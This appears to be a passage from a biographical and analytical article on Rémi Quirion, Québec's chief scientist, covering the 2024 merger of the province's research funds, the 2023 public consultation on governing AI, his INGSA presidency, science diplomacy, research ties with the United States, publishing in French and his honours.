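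Quirion supported the bill, largely on practical grounds. A law on the governance of state-owned enterprises was due to apply to the funds by June 2024. Without a merger, the government would have had to appoint three board chairs and 45 members, two-thirds of whom received no money from the funds. Any joint programme already needed approval from three boards, which discussed it separately. The funds also had no committees to judge applications from students whose projects crossed two or three fields.

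Many researchers disagreed. By 3 April, some 2,000 professors and other higher-education staff had signed a letter against the bill, according to the FQPPU (2024), a federation of university professors' unions and associations. In a separate letter, CIRST (2024), a research centre on science and technology, accused the government of forcing through a major change without proper consultation.

The FQPPU's *Protéger la recherche au Québec* (2024) makes the fullest case against the merger. The federation pointed out that the economy ministry's first mission is economic growth, and it feared for research with no commercial prospects. It was especially worried about the social sciences, humanities and arts, which attract little private money. Much of the work in these fields concerns a particular language or society, which affects where researchers publish and how often others cite them. Common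 rules designed around medicine or engineering would suit these fields badly. The government had created the three funds in 2001 for a similar reason, after deciding that a centralised system no longer served every field well.

Quirion replied before a committee of the National Assembly on 20 March. He said that scientists would remain free to apply for grants on whatever interested them and that 80% of the FRQ's grants went to "free and basic research" (Scientifique en chef du Québec, 2024). The FQPPU answered with an analysis showing that the unconditional share of the FRQ's own funding had fallen substantially under the economy ministry. Both claims can be true, because Quirion was describing how the FRQ spent its money and the federation how the government provided it. The federation's figure is more worrying, because a funder whose income comes with conditions will eventually have less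 to spend on whatever scientists propose.

The bill became law on 9 May and took effect on 1 June 2024. The merger went ahead despite its critics, but the final text, *Bill 44* (Gazette officielle du Québec, 2024), addresses some of their concerns. The FRQ's annual plan must give "preponderance" to research that scientists initiate themselves. It must also list funding for each of the three sectors separately and aim to keep their shares stable. Each sector has an advisory committee whose members come mostly from universities and other research institutions, as Quirion had asked. However, the minister approves the plan and the criteria for judging applications, so the worry about political control still has some basis.

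### One person in two jobs

The merger also raised the question of whether one person should both advise the government and head its research funder. The arrangement is practical because the head of the FRQ knows who is working on what and can start new research when a ministry has a question that nobody has studied. FRQ partnerships, many of them with ministries, grew from C$17.2 million in 2011–12 to C$45.5 million in 2023–24. Quirion and the FRQ argued that this gives ministries a useful distance from the research, since the scientists do it independently.

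Ontario abolished a similar post after a change of government, and Quirion attributed the survival of Québec's to its basis in law. The Chief Scientist's second job, running the FRQ, probably also protects the post, since a government that abolished it would need to find someone else to do that job.

The main argument against the arrangement is that it makes the adviser depend on the person he advises. The government appoints the chief scientist and decides whether to renew the term, and much of the FRQ's money comes through the minister. A chief scientist who gives unwelcome advice might fear for the research budget and his own job. Under the 2011 law, the boards of the three funds evaluated the chief scientist's performance before each renewal, even though he chaired all three.

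The FQPPU proposed that the National Assembly appoint the chief scientist, as it does the ombudsman. It also wanted the law to say how he should consult other scientists before giving an opinion, because scientists hold several defensible views on many questions. It did not ask for the two jobs to go to different people. The legislature adopted neither of its proposals.

The double role could also affect scientists, if those who rely on FRQ grants hesitate to contradict its head. The letter with 2,000 signatures suggests that many did not hesitate, at least when they could object together. Quirion may well have been right about the 3% goal, but a chief scientist who tells the government to spend more on research is also asking for money for his own organisation.

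Bill 44 brought these roles together. Quirion advised the minister on research policy, defended the minister's bill to FRQ-funded scientists, and welcomed a clause extending his advisory role to the whole cabinet. The new law improves matters somewhat. It provides that the chief scientist works with the independence the job requires, and it has someone else chair the FRQ's board, which now evaluates him only as chief executive. But he still works within a mandate from the minister.

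### The 2023 consultation on governing AI

In April 2023 the government asked the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec to lead a public discussion on how to govern artificial intelligence. A month earlier, prominent researchers including Yoshua Bengio of Montréal had called for a pause of at least six months in developing advanced AI systems. Luc Sirois, the province's chief innovator, directed the work. His team consulted about 250 experts on six themes, received more than 420 responses to a public questionnaire and held a forum for nearly 1,500 people.

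Fifteen people shared responsibility for the themes. Quirion co-led the group on investment in research and the private sector with Julien Billot, head of Scale AI, and Luc Vinet, head of IVADO, two organisations that connect AI researchers with companies and public bodies. The group held its research workshop at the FRQ's Montréal office on 27 June 2023. In his opening remarks, summarised in the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec's *Le cadre des investissements en recherche et dans le secteur privé*, Quirion recalled that Québec researchers had helped create the Montréal Declaration, a set of principles for responsible AI. He also stressed the importance of OBVIA, an observatory the FRQ had created to study AI's effects on society, whose partners included social scientists and companies.

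The participants said that public money should promote responsible innovation, but that nobody had defined "responsible" precisely. They wanted criteria for investment in AI research and measures of its social as well as financial returns. They also wanted grants lasting three to seven years, with more tolerance of failure, so that researchers from different fields would take the risk of working together. Other ideas included labels on AI systems, like the nutrition tables on food, and a course on AI for politicians. Some warned that too much regulation could slow innovation.

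The group also called for more investment in research and simpler funding programmes. Of the 18 people it lists as consulted on research, three were FRQ directors and others worked for universities, Google and IBM. They knew the subject well, but many belonged to organisations that stood to gain from a larger research budget.

The final report, *Prêt pour l'IA* (Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy, 2024), went further than the group on regulation. In it, the council made 12 priority recommendations and 25 others. The first was a framework law for the public and private sectors, with stricter rules for AI systems that pose greater risks to people's rights. The law could, for example, give people the right to know when they are dealing with an AI system. The second was an authority independent of the executive to enforce the law and draft regulations. The report also covered jobs, education, research and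 the government's own use of AI. These were the council's recommendations, so they are not evidence that Quirion personally favoured a particular kind of regulation.

The following month, the government introduced Bill 44, which dealt with research and its funding. The bill created neither the framework law nor the authority, but it kept the province's existing commission on ethics in science and technology. In 2024–25, Quirion's office and the Treasury Board secretariat ran 18 training webinars for the public service on climate change, AI and disinformation. Nearly 3,600 people took part, 89% of them from Québec's public administration.

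Quirion's statements on AI were mostly about research and advice. In his speech on Bill 44, he used AI to defend basic research, arguing that work on mathematics and algorithms had led to a technology in which Québec was a world leader. In an interview with University Affairs, he said that science advisers should use tools like ChatGPT for basic information on unfamiliar subjects, as long as they checked it. But based on his own experience of the job, he thought that elected officials would continue to trust advisers because of the human connection, which AI could not replace. This argument would apply even if AI never made mistakes, though it assumes that politicians will still want a person to answer their questions.

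### Departure and successor

Quirion announced his departure in the spring of 2025. On 2 May, *Un apport remarquable à l'écosystème de recherche scientifique pendant quatorze ans* (2025), from the Cabinet de la ministre de l'Économie, said that he would leave that autumn, at the end of his third term. He stayed longer, writing in his message in the 2024–25 annual report that the handover would take place in the spring of 2026. Jérôme Dupras took office on 15 June 2026, according to the Chief Scientist of Québec website.

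Quirion had advised his successor to listen, to avoid imposing his own agenda and to win a few small victories early. Dupras is an ecological economist from the Université du Québec en Outaouais who studies what biodiversity contributes to human well-being. He is also the bassist and a founder of Les Cowboys Fringants, one of Québec's most popular bands, so he began the job far better known to the public than Quirion had been. In a Canadian Press interview that CJME carried in September 2026, he named protecting basic research among his priorities. He planned to brief the incoming government on research after the Québec election on 5 October.

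## Leading INGSA, science diplomacy and honours

Since 2021, Quirion has led the International Network for Governmental Science Advice (INGSA), which trains science advisers, publishes guidance, and brings advisers together with officials and academics. It has no authority over any government. According to INGSA's *Governance*, it is a New Zealand charity with a secretariat at the University of Auckland and a board that includes elected leaders. Its *Mission & Strategy* states that it does not promote any one way of organising science advice. This helps INGSA work with very different governments, but gives it little basis for criticising one that ignores its scientists. INGSA has more than 6,500 members in over 160 countries, but membership is free, so the total reflects interest more than influence.

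The Canadian Science Policy Centre credits Quirion with "founding leadership" of INGSA, but the network's own history, *Our Story*, names other people. A 2012 commentary in *Nature* by Doubleday and Wilsdon prompted Steven Wilson, head of the International Council for Science, to ask Peter Gluckman, New Zealand's chief science adviser, to set up a meeting on the subject. More than 220 delegates from over 40 countries met in Auckland in August 2014 and called for a permanent network. Quirion may have helped in those early years, but the history does not support calling him a founder. His later contribution is clearer, as INGSA's *Partners and Stakeholders* describes the FRQ and the Chief Scientist as long-term partners who made much deeper work possible in North America and the French-speaking world.

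Gluckman chaired INGSA from 2014 to 2021, according to *Science System Advisory Group members*, a page from New Zealand's business ministry (MBIE). INGSA elected Quirion to succeed him the year its fourth international conference took place in Montréal, with the Canadian and Québec governments as partners. Allen, Mills and colleagues (2024) note in *The Transformation Imperative* that the FRQ then housed the president's office.

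Quirion seems to have kept the INGSA presidency when he left the Québec post in June 2026. A commentary by Quirion, Corbeil and Morissette (2026), *Making Science Diplomacy (SD) Work*, carries the byline "INGSA Office of the President" and mentions Québec's new international policy of June 2026, so it dates from that month or later. INGSA's website also lists him as president, but his entry is dated November 2024. He probably still held the post in late 2026, but neither source is recent enough to confirm this.

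### The French-speaking network

One of Quirion's first projects as president was a science advice network for French-speaking countries. A background report from the office of the Chief Scientist of Québec (2023) says he wanted it to build skills, share experience and support governments. The network was also meant to raise Québec's standing. The same report talks of positioning the province as the French-speaking leader in using science for public policy, which would bring it useful partnerships.

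The argument for a separate network came out of a day of discussion at the 2021 conference. The summary by the Chief Scientist of Québec (2023) concludes that French-speaking states make different choices about science advice because of their cultural features. This is partly true, but Québec, France and Niger share a language, not institutions, and a ministry in Niger may have more in common with one in an English-speaking neighbour. The practical argument is stronger, since officials who don't work comfortably in English benefit little from training in it.

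Quirion announced the new division at that conference, according to Research Money's *New science advice network established for French speaking nations*. A call for proposals to run it followed in April 2022. On 3 November 2022, at a Montréal forum attended by more than 300 people in person or online, he named the winning team, led by Mathieu Ouimet of Université Laval in Québec City. The network, known by its French initials, RFICS, has its secretariat there. Damien Cesselin, an official of the parliamentary assembly of French-speaking countries, leads the European branch, and Mahaman Tidjani Alou, a professor in Niamey, Niger, leads the African one.

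The FRQ promised C$1.5 million over five years and partner universities promised nearly C$800,000, according to Université Laval's *Le Réseau francophone international en conseil scientifique est né* (2022). Together, that is about C$460,000 a year for a network that covers parts of at least three continents. CIRANO, a Montréal research centre, lists six institutions that supported the bid, all in Québec.

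In testimony published by openparliament.ca, Quirion told a House of Commons committee that the network was meant to expand the capacity to advise elected representatives and senior officials in French-speaking countries. He expected an indirect benefit for citizen science, in which members of the public take part in research, because politicians who knew about it could discuss it with their constituents.

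The network has since produced some research and training. RFICS and CIRST's *Concours de stage postdoctoral RFICS* (2024) offered C$50,000 for a year of postdoctoral research on science advice. Suggested topics included how governments and legislatures use science and how politicians politicise it. CIRST, a research centre, opposed the merger of the FRQ's three funds in spring 2024, but the two sides still worked together. Quirion also spoke at an RFICS webinar on the role of a chief scientist. RFICS's *Appel à communications* (2026) invited papers for a two-day conference in Trois-Rivières, Québec, in May 2026.

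These activities fit the network's mandate, but they took place mostly in Québec or online, and none shows that a French-speaking government now uses evidence differently. Three and a half years is a short time for that kind of change. The theme of the 2026 conference was strengthening links between practitioner groups in different French-speaking countries, which suggests that the network was still building its basic connections.

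### Europe and Africa

INGSA opened chapters in Africa in 2016 and in Asia and Latin America in 2017, before Quirion became president. A European chapter followed only in 2025, perhaps because the European Commission already had its own science advice mechanism and worked with INGSA directly. The first step towards it was a meeting in London in May 2023 on a research programme about how language and culture affect science advice, according to the 2022–23 report of the Chief Scientist of Québec.

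The European chapter held its first conference at Queen's College, Oxford, on 31 March 2025, and Quirion gave the opening speech. The programme, which the Fonds de recherche du Québec (2025) included in its travel disclosures, was about trust and reliability. Three of the speakers came from the European Commission and most of the others from universities. Antoine Rauzy spoke for RFICS, the French-speaking network.

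INGSA held its fifth international conference in Kigali in 2024 with the Rwandan government, the first in the series in Africa. Quirion also travelled to Africa for the FRQ, and the two roles often overlapped. In South Africa in December 2022, he spoke at the World Science Forum and held meetings for RFICS, according to the Fonds de recherche du Québec (2023). A month earlier, at the summit of French-speaking countries in Tunisia, he had signed a research agreement between the FRQ and the Tunisian government. It was the FRQ's second with a French-speaking African country, after Morocco.

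He returned to South Africa at the end of 2024 for a forum in Pretoria, where he had organised a session on climate research focused on wildfires and floods. The FRQ and South Africa's National Research Foundation signed a declaration there on joint research and exchanges of researchers.

Such agreements support research rather than helping governments take advice. The Canadian Science Policy Centre calls Quirion's work on science advice in the Global South "especially impactful", but it doesn't name a government that changed its practice as a result. The Kigali conference is better evidence of INGSA's reach in Africa, because a national government helped run it.

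### Science advice and science diplomacy

Science diplomacy means using scientific cooperation in relations between countries, and using diplomacy to make that cooperation possible. Quirion's main argument is that it depends on good science advice at home. *Two Ways That Science Advice Underpins Science Diplomacy*, which he wrote with Allen and colleagues, argues that states without such advice lack common reference points, and that scientific evidence can then lose legitimacy abroad. Good advice lets diplomats agree on what the problem is and keep talks moving when politics gets in the way. For example, two countries that share a fish stock will struggle to divide the catch if they can't agree on how many fish there are.

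In 2016 Quirion published a paper on science advisory systems in Canada with Arthur Carty, Paul Dufour and Ramia Jabr. In 2024 he gave the Bromley Memorial Lecture, *Democracy and Science Diplomacy: A Key Role for Science Advisors*, at the University of Ottawa. Dufour (2025) recalls in *Celebrating Quebec's –and the globe's– chief scientist* that the lecture covered Quirion's policy experiments and the difficulties of working with so many ministers.

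Dufour describes the 2016 paper as an attempt to codify Canada's experience, "if that is actually possible". He admires Quirion, but his doubt is serious. He regards science advice as an art that depends on people skills and that advisers learn by doing. INGSA wants governments to get their evidence through permanent, institutional channels. If Dufour is right, new offices and training courses can help only to a limited extent. Quirion's career partly supports both views. He learned the job from colleagues abroad, but he also believed that the post had survived because it had a basis in law.

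It is also unclear whether science diplomacy works. A researcher quoted in University Affairs' *Science diplomacy could bolster Canada's research reputation* hoped for more studies of its "actual impact". Researchers on the same project also planned to examine whether the ideal of science as a universal activity is compatible with growing demands for national security. Quirion discussed a similar problem at a UNESCO meeting of ministers in March 2025, on a panel about keeping research both open and secure.

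Quirion and colleagues accept that the world has become less favourable to cooperation. They cite a model by Turekian and Gluckman in which science diplomacy is partly aspirational, partly pragmatic and partly transactional. This case is more modest than the claim that science brings countries together, and more convincing because it allows for governments that cooperate out of self-interest. Quirion and colleagues also report that science diplomacy has been an explicit part of Québec's international policy since June 2026, after lobbying by the Chief Scientist and other scientists.

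### The research chairs

The FRQ's chairs in science diplomacy could provide some of the missing research. In October 2024 the FRQ, Université Laval and Sorbonne Université in Paris agreed to plan a joint chair, which Quirion called the first of a series, according to Université Laval (2024). In January 2025 the FRQ launched a programme that led to seven more. Some accounts give seven chairs and others eight, apparently depending on whether they count the Laval chair. All eight officially began work as a network in Montréal on 25 March 2026.

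Quirion lists the chairs' subjects in *Quebec launches network of research chairs in science diplomacy*. At Polytechnique Montréal, Pooneh Maghoul leads a chair on cooperation in the Arctic and outer space, two harsh environments where the law has not kept up with human activity. Catherine Régis at the Université de Montréal studies how science diplomacy could help countries govern AI, and how AI could help people practise science diplomacy. Her team plans a regularly updated map of AI governance initiatives worldwide. The other five chairs in the group of seven deal with fish stocks, food security in Africa, climate, inclusion in early childhood education, and Indigenous knowledge. The Laval chair, held by Anna-Lena Rüland, is on science diplomacy in general.

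Each of the seven chairs receives C$50,000 a year from the FRQ for five years, according to Polytechnique Montréal's *Creation of Quebec's first engineering chair specializing in science diplomacy* (2025). That is the value of two FRQ doctoral scholarships, so the chairs depend heavily on their universities and on the foreign funding that the programme requires. Besides doing research, they have to train diplomats and pass on useful knowledge. A chair with those duties may find it awkward to report that science diplomacy achieves little, which is a reason for researchers outside the chairs to study its impact too.

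### Research ties with the United States

In March 2025 Quirion and Mona Nemer, the Canadian government's chief science adviser, published an editorial in *Science* on research relations between Canada and the United States. The Trump administration had begun cutting research budgets and programmes. According to the 2024–25 report of the Chief Scientist of Québec, they argued that the two countries should maintain and strengthen their scientific cooperation because it drives innovation across North America.

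In that report's opening message, Quirion wrote that he had thought such attacks on science unimaginable in the world's leading scientific power. He also saw a unique opportunity for Québec and Canada to take a leading position and attract researchers from abroad. These two aims are hard to reconcile, because a scientist who moves from Boston to Montréal strengthens Québec but weakens an American partner. The conflict is smaller when the scientist has already lost a grant or a job and might otherwise leave research.

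### Publishing in French

Quirion wants more researchers to publish in French and their work to be easier to find. In April 2023 he led an international forum on the subject in Montréal. Participants favoured using several major scientific languages and called on funders and universities to encourage publication in open-access French journals. The FRQ also created monthly prizes for research publications in French, open to researchers and students across Canada.

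A survey of FRQ award holders before the forum showed how hard this would be. About 92% recognised the importance of promoting French in science, but 48.5% published only in English. A paper in French reaches fewer colleagues and so may bring fewer citations, which gives someone looking for a first permanent job a good reason to choose English. Quirion's own papers on brain receptors, including those on acetylcholine and CGRP, appeared in English.

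The case for French is stronger for research about a French-speaking society, where the people most affected may not read English. It is also stronger for reviews and summaries than for new laboratory findings that specialists everywhere need to read. In May 2024 Québec and France signed a partnership to make scientific work in French easier to find online. Quirion co-chaired its scientific committee with Étienne Ghys of the French Academy of Sciences. Better search tools would help readers find French papers, but they wouldn't remove the career advantage of publishing in English. Funders and universities would have to give less weight to citation counts to do that, as the FRQ has begun to do.

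### Honours

Quirion's earlier honours mostly recognised his scientific career. He became a knight of the Ordre national du Québec, the province's highest honour, in 1993 or 2003, depending on the biography. The later date is more plausible, because he was not yet director of the Douglas centre in 1993. The order promoted him to Grand officier, its top rank, in 2026. He is also an Officer of the Order of Canada. The Canadian Science Policy Centre dates that appointment to 2007 and some other biographies date it to 2006, possibly because the order often holds its ceremonies some time after it announces appointments.

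In 2004 he won the Prix Wilder-Penfield, the Québec government's prize for biomedical research, and in 2019 he entered the Canadian Medical Hall of Fame. He was later honoured more for his work in science advice and diplomacy. Belgium made him a Commander of the Order of the Crown in November 2024 for his contribution to its scientific relations with Québec. South Africa's science minister gave him an award for science diplomacy at the Pretoria forum, and Québec's institute of public administration honoured him in December for promoting the use of evidence in the civil service. Sorbonne Université awarded him an honorary doctorate on 25 March 2025 for his work in both neuroscience and science diplomacy. That May, Acfas made him an emeritus member, partly for his support of science in French.

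The Canadian Science Policy Centre gave him its lifetime achievement award in November 2025, citing his support for research across disciplines, international collaboration and public engagement with science. The University of Ottawa gave him an honorary doctorate in 2026 for much the same reasons. Its citation repeats several of the Centre's phrases almost word for word, so the two texts should not count as independent assessments. The university usefully credited him with his work as INGSA's president and left out the claim about its founding.
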